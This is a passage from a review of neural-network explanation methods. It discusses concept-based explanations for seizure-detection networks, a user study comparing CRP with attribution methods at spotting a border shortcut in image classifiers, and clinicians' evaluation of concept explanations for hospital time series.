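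Kuschel and colleagues applied the method to networks that detect epileptic seizures and assess the wearer's state. The weights are easy to combine across patients because every patient has the same components. But a component can have a weight of zero even if the network uses it. If a fast heart rate and violent movement would each be enough to signal a seizure, the search can remove either one and keep the other. The method also requires a formula for every concept, so it can't use infection or most other diagnoses as concepts.

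### Do combined explanations help people?

Achtibat and colleagues tested this with photographs. They trained two image networks, one of which had learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Participants saw explanations for pictures with the border and had to say whether it had affected the prediction. The researchers recruited 125 people online and gave each group of 25 a different kind of explanation: CRP with example images, or one of four ordinary attribution methods. These are the results for CRP, the best of the four and the worst:

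| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered (%) | Correct when it did not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1 | 72.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7 | 49.7 |

People who saw integrated gradients did little better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, yet they were the most confident group. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that people are often confident when they misread saliency maps. CRP led to significantly more correct answers than any other method, but its users rated it the least clear, perhaps because it gave them much more to look at.

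The study doesn't show which part of the CRP explanation helped. Participants who received it saw separate maps for several units as well as example images, and the examples alone might have revealed the border. The participants also knew which fault to look for. A doctor checking a hospital model usually doesn't know this, and would have to interpret stretches of vital signs instead of pictures of a black frame.

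The clinicians who compared TI-SAE with integrated gradients on hospital time series preferred the concept-based explanations. But they judged written summaries and did not have to find a fault or make a decision. Mincu and colleagues call for a more demanding test of whether concept explanations help doctors choose a treatment and whether their patients do better as a result.
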